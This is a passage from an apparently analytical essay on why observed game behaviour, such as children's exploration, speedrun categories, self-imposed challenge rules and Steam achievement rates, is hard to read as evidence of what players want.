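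It is less clear why players wanted promising elements. The people in these two experiments earned ten cents for each element they found, so they had a reason to prefer elements that lead to others. The unpaid players behaved much like the paid players of *Tiny Alchemy*. They may have enjoyed having more options, but someone who just wanted a large collection would make the same choices, and the game shows players their collection as it grows. Brändle and her co-authors also mention that players may set their own goals. Someone trying to make a solar cell would take a different path from someone trying to make chicken soup, and averaging over thousands of players would hide both goals.

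### Children who keep trying worse options

Experiments with a few simple choices make it easier to check whether players know what they are giving up. In *It's not the treasure, it's the hunt*, Sumner, Steyvers and Sarnecka (2019) gave 159 children, most aged three to eight, fifteen coins each to spend on three machines. One machine always dispensed a ball with a sticker in it, one did so half the time, and one never did. The balls stayed in view in front of each machine, so the children did not have to remember the results.

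The children used the winning machine only 45% of the time. Afterwards, 128 of them named it as their favourite, and nearly all of those who gave a reason said that it gave the most winning balls. The children also went along the row from left to right more often than chance would predict, and some did so throughout the game.

*Young children would rather explore than get rewards, study finds* (Grabmeier, 2020) reports a similar experiment by Nathaniel Blanco and Vladimir Sloutsky. Thirty-two four-year-olds and 34 adults made 100 choices among four cartoon aliens, which always gave 10, 3, 2 and 1 virtual candies respectively. The children could trade their candies for stickers. Adults chose the best alien 86% of the time and children 43%, although 20 of the 22 children who took a memory test knew which alien was best. If the children spread their other choices evenly, they earned about 5.4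 candies per turn out of a possible 10.

If an observer assumes that every player wants candy and values each candy at 1, the best Boltzmann-rational fit to these figures has a β of about 0.37 for the adults and 0.1 for the children. The lower β makes the children look careless, but they tended to go through the other aliens systematically, so that they never left one unchecked for long. Boltzmann rationality with fixed values cannot produce this pattern because it treats each choice as independent of the last. In a second experiment, three of the four amounts were visible on each turn and one was hidden. Children picked the hidden option about 40% of the time whether or not it was the best one, while adults almost never picked it unless it was.

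In a study by Liquin and Gopnik (2021), *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults*, children seem to have explored more than adults because they were more willing to, not because they expected smaller losses. Players tried blocks that either set off a machine and earned a reward or made them lose something. Adults tended to avoid any block that looked like one that had already caused a loss, so they never discovered that some of these blocks earned a reward. Children expected the same losses as adults but tried more of the blocks, and they learned the rule better. When either group saw the sort of evidence the other usually gathered, it learned about as well as the other group had.

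### Exploring as an investment

All of this behaviour might still raise the score in the long run, as a detour to look for a hidden room full of coins might. According to *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), exploring is rational only for someone who believes that better options may exist. The children in the machine experiment could not be sure that the losing machine would keep losing. Sumner and colleagues suggest that children explore more because they know less about the world and because it seems to them to keep changing.

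Stafford and Dewar (2013), in *Tracing the Trajectory of Skill Learning With a Very Large Sample*, looked for a benefit from early exploration in *Axon*, an online game in which players grow a nerve cell by clicking quickly on nearby targets. They had scores from 854,064 players, though most played only a few times. Players whose scores varied more over their first five games had higher average scores in games six to ten, and the correlation between players' rankings on the two measures was 0.59. If varied early scores are a sign that players were trying different approaches, early exploration seems to help.

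That assumption is doubtful, because a good player's scores can vary more simply because they are higher. Someone who scores between 10,000 and 20,000 and someone who scores between 40,000 and 80,000 may be equally consistent in percentage terms, but the variance of the second player's scores will be about 16 times as large. Stafford and Dewar also found that the best players were ahead from their very first games. They shuffled scores among players to check that the correlation was not due to chance, but shuffling also removes differences in skill, so it cannot rule out skill as the explanation. They doubt that low scores directly cause later improvement, and say that the real test would be to make people explore and see what happens.

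A later study, *Exploration and Skill Acquisition in a Major Online Game* (Stafford, Devlin and colleagues, 2017), measured exploration more directly in 3,475 long-term players of *Destiny*, an online shooting game. It measured how much of the game's world each person had discovered and, using the same formula as input entropy, how evenly they divided their time among the game's six modes. Neither measure had any real relationship with how fast players improved at combat (correlations of 0.04 and −0.02). Players who spread their practice over a longer period did improve faster.

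So exploring *Destiny* does not seem to be a good way to improve at combat. This does not prove that players explored for its own sake, because they may have hoped for a benefit that never came or wanted a different reward. The researchers measured discovery using the Grimoire score, which the game increases when players do something for the first time. A player who ignored combat to raise this number would still be pursuing a visible score, though not the one the researchers used to measure skill.

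### How to tell the two apart

One experiment that could separate exploring for its own sake from exploring to improve is to give players the information they would otherwise have to explore to find. Sumner and her co-authors cite earlier studies in which children saw the reward that every option would have given, including the options they had not chosen, and went for the largest. This suggests that children sample worse options to find something out, not because they enjoy variety or pressing different buttons. It does not settle whether they want the information for its own sake or for later use.

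Another approach is to change the instructions. Sumner and her co-authors gave 72 adults the machine game and told some that they would be judged on stickers and others on how well they learned what each machine did. The adults told to learn used the winning machine about as often as the children did. But they did not differ from the other adults by a statistically reliable amount, so this is only weak evidence that the children were trying to learn.

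The most direct test is what players do when the game is about to end. Information helps less in winning stickers as the coins run out, and on the last coin it doesn't help at all, so a player who explores only to win more stickers should stop before then. The children used the winning machine more as the game went on, but shifted toward it only about half as fast as the adults. A child who knows which machine always gives stickers and puts the fifteenth coin into another one may be learning something for a future game, but is no longer trying to win stickers in this one.

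## Speedruns and self-imposed rules

Unlike most children who pass up stickers, speedrunners write down what they are trying to do. A *speedrun* is an attempt to finish a game as fast as possible, and a *speedrun category* is a community's definition of what a run must complete and may use. Nintendo's *Super Mario 64* (1996) has five main categories. The best runs take a little over six minutes in the shortest category and more than an hour and a half in the longest.

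In the game, Mario explores a castle and collects power stars from the levels inside it. There are 120 stars, and four doors stay shut until Mario has 8, 30, 50 and 70 of them, according to The Gold Split, a speedrunning newsletter. The designers meant players to collect at least 70 before the final fight with the villain, Bowser, but TASVideos notes that a few bugs let Mario through the doors with fewer stars than they require. The most famous is the backwards long jump. SDA Knowledge Base's *Super Mario 64* attributes it to a small oversight by the programmers, who set no reasonable limit on Mario's backward speed. A player who repeats the jump in the right place can build up enough speed to pass through a locked door.

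### Categories as objectives

SDA Knowledge Base's *What is a speedrun?* treats a speedrun as a shortest-path problem in which the length of the path is the number of frames. A frame is one step of the program, and a typical game runs about 60 frames a second and checks the controller at each one. In a game with only two buttons, a player could press neither, one, the other or both, which gives four options per frame and 4^60, or about 10^36, possible sequences in one second.

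Each category then has four parts: a start, a finishing condition, a set of permitted actions and a cost per frame. If every frame costs 1, the reward function is

R = −(number of frames from start to finish)

for a run that meets the finishing condition using only permitted actions. Any other run doesn't count. Speedrun.com, the site that hosts the leaderboards, asks for almost the same list. Its *Moderation Rules* require every category to state when timing starts, when it ends and what extra restrictions apply.

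Speedrunners of many games use the same four category names. In *any%*, they finish as fast as they can, however little of the game they complete. In *100%*, they have to collect or complete everything, and each community decides what "everything" means. In *low%*, they pick up as little as possible. In *glitchless* runs, they avoid bugs, or at least the ones their community has banned.

*Super Mario 64* runners instead name their categories after star counts. According to *RTA Guide/120 Star* on Ukikipedia, a wiki about the game, the clock starts when the console turns on and stops when Mario collects the big star at the end. The categories below all start and end this way and have a penalty of 1 per frame, so they differ only in what else a run must include and what it may use.

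| Category | Usual type | Extra finishing condition | Permitted actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 Star | any% and low% | none | anything except collecting a power star |
| 16 Star | any% with some skips banned | none | no side backwards long jump; the 30-star door may be skipped only with the help of a rabbit called MIPS |
| 70 Star | close to glitchless | none | no backwards long jumps, no rabbit trick, no getting round a star requirement |
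| 120 Star | 100% | all 120 stars | anything |

The fifth category, 1 Star, follows nearly the same route as 0 Star. According to Ukikipedia's *RTA Guide/0/1 Star*, 0 Star runners also use a much more precise trick to skip the level Dire, Dire Docks.

The 0 Star category counts as both any% and low% because the fastest known way to finish is also the one with the fewest stars. According to TASVideos, the minimum fell from 70 stars to 31, 16, 1 and finally 0 as players found new ways past the doors, and each discovery produced a new category.

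### The same star in different categories

One of the 120 stars in *Super Mario 64*, "Shell Shreddin' for Red Coins", is in a snowy level near the top of the castle. Suppose fetching it takes a minute, or 1,800 frames at the game's 30 frames a second.

In 120 Star, the runner has to take that minute, because the run isn't finished without this star. In 0 Star, collecting it voids the run. In 70 Star, collecting it usually wastes time. Ukikipedia's *RTA Guide/70 Star* describes a standard route that reaches 70 without it, so a runner on that route who collected it anyway would lower R by 1,800 and gain nothing.

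The beginners' route for 70 Star does include the red-coin star. The standard route replaces it with a star for collecting 100 coins in a difficult level, but a beginner who tried that would probably fail and lose more time than they saved. Beginners and experts in this category have the same reward function but different skills, so an observer who sees a 70 Star runner take the easy star should not conclude that the runner likes red coins.

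The number of stars is the nearest thing *Super Mario 64* has to a visible score, but it is very weak evidence of what speedrunners want. In November 2024 a runner called Suigi became the first person to hold the records in all five categories at once. He avoids every star in some runs and collects every star in others. No single value for a star would explain both, but anyone who knows which category he is running can understand his behaviour.

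### Who sets the rules

Runners make the rules, often from scratch. When it became possible to finish *Super Mario Galaxy* without collecting any coins, power-ups or "star bits", a player asked in a forum thread, *New Category now theoretically possible, need help fleshing out "rules"*, what the rules and the name should be. The SDA Knowledge Base suggests weighing the time a restriction adds against the challenge it adds. By this standard, a new category is clearly worthwhile only if it is much more challenging and not much longer.

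Glitches cause most of the arguments about speedruns. Scully-Blaker, in *A Practiced Practice*, separates what a game's world leads players to expect (its *implicit rules*) from what the program allows (its *explicit rules*). In *The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time*, players expect closed doors to stop the hero, Link, but the program lets him through one important door after a well-timed sideways hop. On this view speedrunners are not cheating, because nobody can break an explicit rule. Scully-Blaker calls a run that largely respects the implicit rules a *finesse run*, and one that uses glitches to skip parts of the game a *deconstructive run*. The paper's example of a deconstructive run is a 0 Star run from 2011, which took 6 minutes and 41 seconds and relied on pausing the game to act on exact frames.

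In *Twere Well It Were Done Quickly*, Ricksand objects that many tricks fit neither description. Link can jump off a ledge while holding a bomb so that the explosion throws him further, or die on purpose so that the game revives him closer to where he needs to go. The designers' ideal player would do neither, but the explosion and the revival both work as intended, so they are not glitches. Ricksand borrows a better distinction from the YouTuber EZScape. A *glitch* is an unintended mechanic with an unintended result, while an *exploit* is an intended mechanic with an unintended result.

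Runners must still decide which exploits a glitchless run may use. *Ocarina of Time* runners voted on a list of permitted and banned techniques. Ricksand finds this arbitrary, since the same run could set a record or be disqualified depending only on its date. He also considers treating the program as the rulebook, but this would allow every glitch and cheat code. Judging exploits by what the game is meant to test would be too strict. It would rule out most of them, such as dying on purpose to travel faster, because designers don't intend them.

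Ricksand himself proposes that runners should allow a technique if it does not contradict what is true in the game's fictional world. In Link's world, explosions push people and walls are solid, so runners could use the bomb jump but could not slip through a wall. Ricksand admits that fans could explain any glitch as magic, and that the test does not help with abstract games. It would also disqualify many existing glitchless runs, which he is willing to accept.

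Ricksand may be right about how runners should choose their rules, but to infer what a runner wants, an observer needs to know the rules the runner actually followed on the day of the run. If the community banned a trick in March, a runner who stops using it in April has not lost interest in speed.

Hemmingsen (2020) argues in *Code is Law* that speedrunners, in runs that allow glitches, treat a game's code as natural laws rather than rules. When Dick Fosbury began going over the high-jump bar backwards, he found a new use for physics without breaking any rule of the sport. A runner who slips through a wall does much the same with the game's physics. The actual rules of speedrunning concern how the player interacts with the game world. Runners may not modify the console, change the code, use cheat codes or splice several attempts into one video.

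Speedrunners ban cheat codes even though the programmers put them in the game. *Sonic the Hedgehog* runners may not use the code that lets players choose a level, but they may use glitches that skip almost all of a level. Both make the game easier, so a concern for skill does not explain why only the code is banned. Hemmingsen argues that speedrunners care more about subverting the designers' intentions than about knowledge of the game or skill, and using a code the designers provided does not subvert their intentions.

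This is unlikely to be the whole explanation. SDA Knowledge Base mentions that runners of *Bucky O'Hare* use a cheat code that unlocks a mode so hard that people once thought it impossible. Hemmingsen could reply that finishing an impossible mode is subversive too. A simpler explanation is that runners choose codes by whether they make a run interesting or dull. They seem to judge some glitches the same way. In *Grand Theft Auto: Vice City*, a glitch that jumps to the end credits cut the any% record from about 53 minutes to 12. Runners accepted it but also created a category without it so they could keep playing the longer run.

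*Super Mario 64* runners have not settled all their rules. In the forum thread *Question about category rules*, one player asks why 70 Star bans backwards long jumps even inside levels, where they skip no doors, when it allows other tricks that look like major glitches. Another replies that the subject comes up fairly often and never gets a satisfying answer, and that lifting the ban would change the route by about five seconds in a 46-minute run. The first player also points out that nothing in the written rules for 1 Star stops someone from entering a run with 70 stars. A general good-faith rule covers this by banning entries that exploit technicalities against the spirit of a category. So a researcher with the written rules would still not have the complete objective.

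### Resets and practice

Published runs make speedrunners look almost flawless. Velasco (2026) reports in *Super Mario Speedrunner In Full Cosplay Comes 2 Frames Shy* that a *Super Mario Bros.* runner came within two frames (about a thirtieth of a second) of a perfect run during a Halloween livestream in 2026.

A log of every attempt looks very different. Hemmingsen cites an estimate by darbian, a well-known runner of the same game, who had finished it in fewer than 2% of 14,000 runs. An observer who took finishing as the goal would see more than 13,000 failures and conclude that darbian was terrible at *Super Mario Bros.*

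What happened in most of those runs was a *reset*. After a mistake, the runner stops the clock and starts again from the beginning. This makes sense because a leaderboard ranks players by their best time. After n attempts, the time that matters is

T = min(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ)

and an attempt that can no longer beat the best so far adds nothing to it, however well the player does from then on. Even a very reliable player will rarely finish under these conditions. Suppose a run contains 40 difficult tricks, and the player succeeds at each one 90% of the time and resets after the first miss. The chance of reaching the end is 0.9^40, or about 1.5%.

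Kotaku reports that Suigi had been streaming for six hours, including four hours of practice and five abandoned attempts, before he began his record 120 Star run in April 2026. He gave up most of those attempts within minutes, but one lasted more than an hour and 20 minutes. He said he was too tired to go on, started again anyway, and finished in 1:35:25, 2.6 seconds faster than his old record.

Practice would confuse an observer further. Many runners used to practise by playing the whole game, but The Gold Split says that Suigi repeated the hardest skips on their own until he could do them five or even ten times in a row. In a log, this would look like a player who keeps returning to the same spot and never gets past it. GrandPOOBear, another runner, spent nine hours learning a trick in *Super Mario Bros. 3* that saves a second and a half.

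Runners play differently when they have only one attempt. In a head-to-head race, a reset usually means losing. According to Ukikipedia, advanced 70 Star runners typically choose a more consistent route for races instead of the fastest one they could try. This is good evidence that they take risks in ordinary attempts because only the best time counts, not because they are careless or enjoy gambling.

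### Restrictions with no clock

Players also invent rules that have nothing to do with speed. In *The Significance of Jeep Tag*, Parker describes a game that he and his school friends made up inside *Halo: Combat Evolved*, a shooting game. One player drives a jeep and scores by running the others over. The others have rocket launchers and grenades, and whoever kills the driver takes over the jeep. Players on foot must not attack one another. The friends had noticed that explosions sent the jeep absurdly high, and they wanted to build a proper game around this.

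*Halo* did not enforce any of this. Parker calls the limits built into the program *fixed rules* and the assumptions about how to play *implied rules*. One implied rule is that players in a deathmatch should kill as many opponents as possible. Players can replace implied rules with *imposed rules* of their own, which Parker calls *expansive gameplay* because the added limits make new kinds of play possible. An observer who had only the *Halo* log would see heavily armed players walk past easy targets. Some of Parker's other examples would be just as confusing. In *Oblivion*, a fantasy game in which characters do not need food or rest, players can require their character to eat regular meals and sleep every night. He also mentions a player who completed a spaceship shooter without scoring a single point.

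The Nuzlocke Challenge is a well-known set of self-imposed rules for the Pokémon games, in which players catch creatures and train them to fight. According to First Person Scholar, the main rules are that players may catch only the first Pokémon they meet in each area, must give every Pokémon a nickname, and must treat one that loses all its health as dead and release it, although the game would normally let it recover. The rules make the game harder and are meant to make players care more about their Pokémon. The game designer and critic Mattie Brice added a rule that replaced "Pokémon" with "slave" and "trainer" with "master", to draw attention to what the games ask players to do. An observer could tell from a log that Brice turned down useful Pokémon, as any Nuzlocke player does, but not that Brice was criticizing the games.

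Some players of *Super Mario 64* try to finish it with as few presses of the A button as possible. Pressing A makes Mario jump, so they have to find other ways to gain height, and may spend hours building up speed to save one press. A speedrunner wouldn't do this, because those hours would count toward the run's time. Other players avoid collecting coins. Ukikipedia's *Coinless Challenge* explains how Mario can use a baby penguin to pass through the side of a mountain and so miss the coins by a cabin door. One star can be earned without coins when attempted by itself, but not in a full run, because the player first has to earn another star by collecting eight red coins.

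Harrington (2020), in *Workshops of Our Own*, argues that players who invent constraints like these are a kind of designer, because they record their ways of playing and share them for others to use. Game developers sometimes adopt these ways of playing too. Parker mentions "Zombie", in which *Halo 2* players switched teams manually whenever a zombie killed them. It became so popular that later *Halo* games included it as an official mode.

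Players of *Old School RuneScape*, an online game by the British company Jagex, normally trade with one another, and a character who can buy good equipment progresses much faster. Some players refused to trade anyway. Old School RuneScape Wiki's *Ironman Mode* says that people called them purists, or said they were playing in a "DIY" style. In October 2014 Jagex turned this restriction into a type of account called an Ironman. An Ironman cannot trade with other players, with a few exceptions, or pick up what other players' kills leave behind. Ultimate Ironmen also cannot store items in a bank. Hardcore Ironmen have one life, and become ordinary Ironmen if they die outside certain safe activities.

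Jagex keeps separate rankings for five of the six current types of Ironman account, which shows that the restriction is an established part of the game. The rankings don't show how common it is, and the wiki gives no figures from Jagex for how many accounts of each type exist.

An official mode makes a player's rule much easier to detect. Before 2014, an observer would have had to notice that a DIY player kept turning down good trades, and then work out why. Now the account type shows the rule. The dungeon game *NetHack* also records players' rules. After its developers learned that people were playing as vegans or pacifists, they made the game track such restrictions and list the ones a player has kept.

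### New objectives and added constraints

Some of these players adopt a new objective, which changes the outcomes they prefer, while others accept an added constraint, which changes the actions they are willing to take. Speedrunners have a new objective because they care about time instead of stars, and the ban on backwards long jumps in 70 Star adds a constraint. An Ironman keeps the game's ordinary objective of raising skill levels but gives up one of the best ways to reach it. Jeep tag changes the scoring and also forbids certain weapons.

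Similar-sounding challenges can involve either an objective or a constraint. Using as few A presses as possible is an objective, because each press makes the run a little worse but a player will still press A when there is no other way. Finishing without coins is a constraint, since collecting even one ends the attempt.

The practical difference is in how players respond to temptation. Someone with an objective makes trade-offs. A DIY player who merely disliked trading would accept a good enough offer, while one who had ruled out trading would refuse every offer, however good. The two can look the same for a long time. Suppose a player is trying to maximize

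R − λ·n

where R is the game's ordinary reward, n is the number of trades and λ is how much the player dislikes each one. If λ is larger than anything the player could gain from a trade, the player never trades, exactly as if there were a ban. An observer who has seen only modest offers cannot tell whether λ is moderate or whether trading is out of the question.

It matters whether a player dislikes trading or is only following a ban on it, because a dislike would probably carry over to other games, while a ban applies only as long as the player keeps to it. Like Suits's golfers, players can accept such a ban without disliking what it forbids, and an Ironman may enjoy trading on another account. An observer who does not know about the ban may infer that the player dislikes useful things, when the player just wants to see how far they can get without them.

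### Leaderboards and status

One could reasonably object that these players are still chasing a score. Speedrunners have leaderboards, Ironmen have rankings, and even a Nuzlocke player can earn other players' admiration. An essay in First Person Scholar says that players impose such limits ultimately for "bragging rights", and connects this to what the media scholar Mia Consalvo calls *gaming capital*, the status that players gain through what they know, own or have done in games.

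Speedrunners and players who set their own rules can still be competitive. The SDA Knowledge Base describes a "World Record Effect", in which runners keep lowering the best time for the chance to be first. Records can also bring press coverage and paying subscribers, and GrandPOOBear streams as a full-time job. Tampere University's *Co-operative Absent-mindedness*, a first-hand account of playing as a group of Ironmen, describes three friends who each played more than 100 hours in two weeks, raising their skills to keep up with other groups. They stayed in the top 10% of the rankings.

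The game's own score is not a good guide to these players' behaviour, even though the objection is right that many of them want to do well by some public measure. *Super Mario 64* does not display a speedrunner's rank, and *Pokémon* does not track which Nuzlocke rules a player has followed. An observer would have to know about the leaderboard or the community before treating rank or rule-following as the goal.

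Rankings also leave out part of what players say they want. Kotaku interviewed several speedrunners and found that many cared more about improving than about records. Orcastraw, who runs *Breath of the Wild*, divided runners into those who run for fun and those who compete, and thought some people put too much emphasis on world records. GrandPOOBear had recently set two world records in one run but was dissatisfied because the run wasn't perfect. The friends in the Ironman group spent most of their evenings chatting about their lives while they clicked, and hardly talked about the game.

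Interviews are weak evidence of runners' motives, since "I want to improve" sounds better than "I want to be famous". Runners' actions are more convincing. According to Nintendo Wire, Suigi cut three seconds from the 16 Star record in July 2026. He already held the record, which had stood for three years, so simply wanting to be first would have given him little reason to try, though he may have wanted to protect his lead or please his viewers.

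Most runners have no realistic hope of first place. A 2025 copy of the *Super Mario 64* leaderboard lists 48,623 runs by 7,939 players, or about six each. That figure fits with people returning to beat their own times, though some of these runs are first attempts in a new category, and some players may want to climb from 900th place to 800th. SDA Knowledge Base suggests that beating your own time stays rewarding because it gets harder with every improvement, whereas a puzzle stops being a challenge once you have solved it.

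A better test is whether people carry on when nobody is ranking them. In *Rule Changes*, iplaymario124 announced that a Mario leaderboard would drop several categories that the moderators considered silly or arbitrary, or that had very few runners. Players could still run them and post the videos, but speedrun.com would no longer track the times. If someone kept practising one of those categories in private and trying to beat their own time, it would be hard to explain their play as an attempt to place on a leaderboard.

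## Completionists and achievement data from Steam

Anyone who plays on a large gaming platform automatically gets a second score, whereas speedrunners have to seek out a leaderboard. An *achievement* is a badge that a platform awards for a stated feat, such as finishing a game on its hardest setting. It appears on the player's profile and usually doesn't affect the game's own score. Microsoft launched the best-known system with the Xbox 360 in 2005. *The Achievement Machine* (Jakobsson, 2011) reports that every boxed game had to offer 1,000 points, divided among at most fifty achievements. A player's total across all their games is their *gamerscore*. After two years among Xbox players, Jakobsson came to see the system as one enormous online game that everyone on Xbox Live plays alongside their other games.

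Steam, the PC games platform run by Valve, has achievements but no official points total, so some players made their own. Kotaku Australia describes one that gives more points for rarer achievements. A *Team Fortress 2* achievement for destroying a million enemies, which only 78 people had, was worth 100 points.

A *completionist* tries to obtain or finish everything a game offers, as a 100% speedrunner does, but without trying to do it quickly. Steam's records should be a good source for counting completionists.

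### How many players finish everything

Cunha, Mendes and Mendes (2024), in *Complexity of Popularity and Dynamics of Within-Game Achievements in Computer Games*, collected records for 16,806 Steam games in February 2021, of which 15,239 were complete enough to use. At least one tracked player had fully completed 11,831 of these games (78%), and no tracked player had fully completed the other 3,408. The second figure is less striking given that 89% of those games had no more than 100 tracked players.

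Completionists are a minority in most popular games. Games completed by at least one player but by no more than a fifth of players account for about 17.3 million players, or 86% of all those counted. These totals appear to be sums over games, so a person with fifty games would count fifty times. A "player" is anyone who has launched the game at least once, even if they quit after ten minutes.

Even the small share of completionists may be too high. Cunha and his co-authors knew how many players unlocked each achievement, but not which players. They seem to have used the share who unlocked the rarest achievement as the share who unlocked them all. If half the players of a game with two achievements earn only the first and half earn only the second, this method would count 50% as completionists, though nobody has both.

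They then sorted each game's achievements from the most common to the rarest and found that the share of players falls roughly exponentially:

f(n) = exp(−βn)

Here f(n) is the share of players who have the nth achievement on the list, and β is how steeply the share falls. (This β is unrelated to the one in Boltzmann rationality.) If β is 0.3, each achievement has about 74% as many holders as the one before it. That is close to the figures for all players of *Gunvein*, an arcade shooting game, in Steam's *Global Gameplay Stats*:

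| n | What the player has to do | Actual share | exp(−0.3n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Earn an extra life through points | 71.5% | 74.1% |
| 2 | Complete both tutorials | 56.1% | 54.9% |
| 4 | Finish on Mild difficulty or higher | 36.6% | 30.1% |
| 6 | Score 3,000,000 in Arcade Mode | 23.9% | 16.5% |
| 7 | Finish on Intense difficulty or higher | 10.6% | 12.2% |
| 9 | Clear the Roguelike mode | 5.8% | 6.7% |

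The achievements are listed in order of popularity, so the share of players who have each one has to fall, and only the shape of the curve is a finding. Cunha and colleagues interpret it as players dropping out at a fixed rate. In *Gunvein*, though, the share more than halves between the sixth achievement and the seventh, where Intense difficulty comes in, which looks more like players stopping because the game became too hard.

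The formula explains more than 70% of the variation (in the logarithm of the share) for about 71% of the completed games and 59% of the others. It fits *Spelunky*, a cave-exploration game, badly. According to GameScrobbler's *Spelunky*, 74.7% of tracked players have the most common achievement, 24.0% have the third most common and 1.3% have the rarest of the twenty. An exponential curve that ended at 1.3% would put the third at about 52%. The percentages could mean that many players soon leave and a few are very persistent, or that the early achievements are unusually hard.

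### Players who sign up to be tracked

The players in the Steam study had linked their accounts to AStats, a site for tracking achievements, so they probably care more about achievements than most people do. *You Have Earned a Trophy* (Kwak, 2022) measured this kind of bias on PlayStation, where achievements are called trophies. The tracking site PSNProfiles lists two completion rates for each trophy, one for all PlayStation players who own the game and one for the site's members. Among members, many trophies had a completion rate of 100%. The rates for all players had no such peak at 100%, and Kwak used only those rates for the rest of the analysis.

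Completion rates also differ between tracking sites. Exophase lists 809 of its 41,971 *Spelunky* players, or 1.9%, as having all twenty achievements. On GameScrobbler, at most 1.3% can have all twenty, because only 1.3% have the rarest one.

The bias probably strengthens the claim that few players complete popular games. If people who sign up to track their achievements seldom finish the list, other people presumably finish it even less often. But the bias also makes it risky to use the figures to measure how much players in general want achievements.

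Completion rates can also rise without players becoming more determined. Kwak found that the average completion rate for Platinum trophies, which typically require a player to earn all the others, rose from 4.2% for games released in 2008 to 39.2% for those released in 2021. Developers had added many easy trophies, while the hard ones stayed hard. Some developers deliberately made their games' trophies easy to attract people who play only for trophies.

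### What a missing achievement means

A player who lacks an achievement may still have wanted it. Jakobsson quotes the games writer Dan Hsu, who had 980 of the 1,000 points in *Call of Duty 4*. For the last 20, he had to finish a level set on an aeroplane within one minute on the hardest difficulty. He spent about eight hours trying and never unlocked the achievement. In the Steam data, he would look the same as someone who had never tried.

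Other players quit a game before they can earn an achievement, or never learn that it exists. Some trophies stay hidden until a player earns them, usually to avoid spoiling the story, and in 2013 and 2015 more than a quarter of the trophies in full-price PlayStation games were hidden. An achievement can also become almost impossible to earn. One in *NBA Live 07* required 1,000 people to be online at once, which happened without planning when the game was new but later took an organised event. Cunha and colleagues add that some games award achievements only in a stricter mode, so a player who turns that mode off can meet every requirement without earning any achievements.

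Some readers of the games site GameSpot mistakenly took a low achievement count as a reason to suspect that a reviewer, Jeff Gerstmann, had not finished *Kane & Lynch* before reviewing it. His profile showed only about three achievements for the game. A colleague explained that he had mostly played on a pre-release console, which does not record achievements on the public network. Achievement rates for *ARC Raiders*, a shooter in which some players decline to fight, may also understate what players have done.

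Earned achievements can be just as hard to interpret as missing ones. In *King Kong*, an early Xbox 360 game, anyone who played through the story once earned every achievement.

### Collecting gold and avoiding it

Some achievements require players to do badly by the game's own standard. *Geometry Wars: Retro Evolved 2* has one called "Smile" for dying on seven particular levels, according to GamesRadar+'s *Geometry Wars*. *Spelunky* is a clearer example because it has achievements for both high and low scores. Its visible score is the money a player collects, and Cheat Code Central's *Spelunky Bonus characters* lists "Big Money", for obtaining 500,000 gold, and "Low Scorer", for completing the game without collecting any treasure.

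In PC Gamer's *I'm trying to unlock all of Spelunky's achievements*, a writer describes pursuing both "Big Money" and "Low Scorer". Suppose she passes 100 gold bars while trying for "Big Money" and picks up 95, then passes another 100 while trying for "Low Scorer" and picks up 5 by accident, which is easy to do because trees and snow hide some of the gold. A bar is worth at least $500, according to the Spelunky Wiki, so the 95 bars she turned down while trying for "Low Scorer" were worth at least $47,500.

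An observer who pools the two sets of runs sees her take 100 of 200 bars. Under Boltzmann rationality, a player who takes something exactly half the time places no value on it, so the observer will conclude that she doesn't care about gold. An observer who separates the runs will see that she cares a great deal about gold in both sets. With the Boltzmann β set to 1, a bar is worth about +2.9 to her in the first set and −2.9 in the second, because the natural logarithm of 95/5 is about 2.9.

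Her other behaviour changes too. A guide on TrophiesHunter's *Low Scorer* page advises players not to explore at all, because they might touch stray gold. Someone using the same log to study curiosity could easily mistake her lack of exploration for a loss of interest in the caves.

She says she rarely pays attention to achievements and took these on to prepare for the sequel, *Spelunky 2*. In Nguyen's terms, avoiding gold was her goal and preparing for the sequel was her purpose. Her list of achievements would show the goal but not the purpose.

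### Maximizing a different number

A visible score explains some players' behavior very well, but a researcher has to look for it on the player's profile instead of in the game. Jakobsson describes *achievement hunters*, who care mainly about their total gamerscore. They play old sports games and children's games that they don't enjoy because the points come easily, and sometimes replay a game in a version from another region because it gives separate achievements.

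Hsu spent eight hours failing to get 20 points. In a fifty-day contest, two Swedish game writers collected about 20,000 points each, or 400 a day. A player who wanted the highest total would have moved on to an easier game, but Hsu wanted to complete this one, and said he did not feel he had done so without the last achievement. Another completionist told Jakobsson that 1,000 points in *Guitar Hero* were worth more to him than 10,000 in "crap games", and that he didn't care whether his total was 20,000 or 200,000.

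A researcher who switches from the game's score to achievements still has to choose whether to measure total points, points weighted by rarity, or the share of achievements completed in the games a player cares about. An achievement hunter and a completionist may earn the same achievements in an easy game. They should differ when the last achievement is slow to earn and worth little, because only the completionist will stay to earn it.

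These numbers don't show whether a player wants the challenge or only the achievement. The *Guitar Hero* player worked for months to master the hardest songs, and remembered standing in front of the television screaming with happiness when he succeeded. David Harr, a car mechanic from Seattle, had played *Perfect Dark Zero* for 50 hours and needed about 40 more for the last two achievements, so he built a machine that started and quit matches for him and finished in about a day. Harr wanted those two achievements but not the play that was supposed to earn them.

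Cruz, Hanus and Fox (2017), in *The need to achieve*, asked players what achievements do for them. According to Kwak's summary, they held focus groups with 36 console owners who had each played at least 50 hours in the previous six months. Some participants said achievements gave them positive feedback, encouraged them to play in different ways and raised their self-esteem. Others found achievements a burden because they meant extra tasks. This fits Jakobsson's interviews and podcasts, but focus groups with 36 keen players cannot show how common each view is.

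Wierzbicki and Rodzeń (2026), in *Achievement Motivation, Meaning in Life, and Well-Being Among Video Game Players*, surveyed 296 students who play video games. Those who aimed at mastery tended to report more meaning in life and, through it, greater well-being. The corresponding link for students who aimed to outperform others was not statistically significant, but the two estimates (0.07 and 0.04) are too close to establish a difference. The survey was not about people who collect achievements, and completionists might have either aim.

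### Whether the badge creates the wish

Players may want to do something only because there is a badge for it. Valve tells developers that one use of achievements is "rewarding users for spending more of their time in-game", and several of the players Jakobsson quotes seem to have noticed that achievements influenced them. One podcast host said of achievements, "They make you want them." Another player played *Yaris*, a free game that he hated, because a friend had an achievement in it. Jakobsson himself once paused a film quiz to look up the answers online so he could catch up with his girlfriend's achievements.

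Stories like these cannot show how often it happens, and most research on badges is also limited. *Harnessing Natural Experiments to Quantify the Causal Effect of Badges* (2017) points out that most earlier studies had no control group, so nobody knew what users would have done without a badge. *Gamifying Testing in IntelliJ* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which programmers who received achievements for testing their code did more of the rewarded actions on average than those who did not. But *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2020) found that badges on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, changed the behaviour of some types of users more than others.

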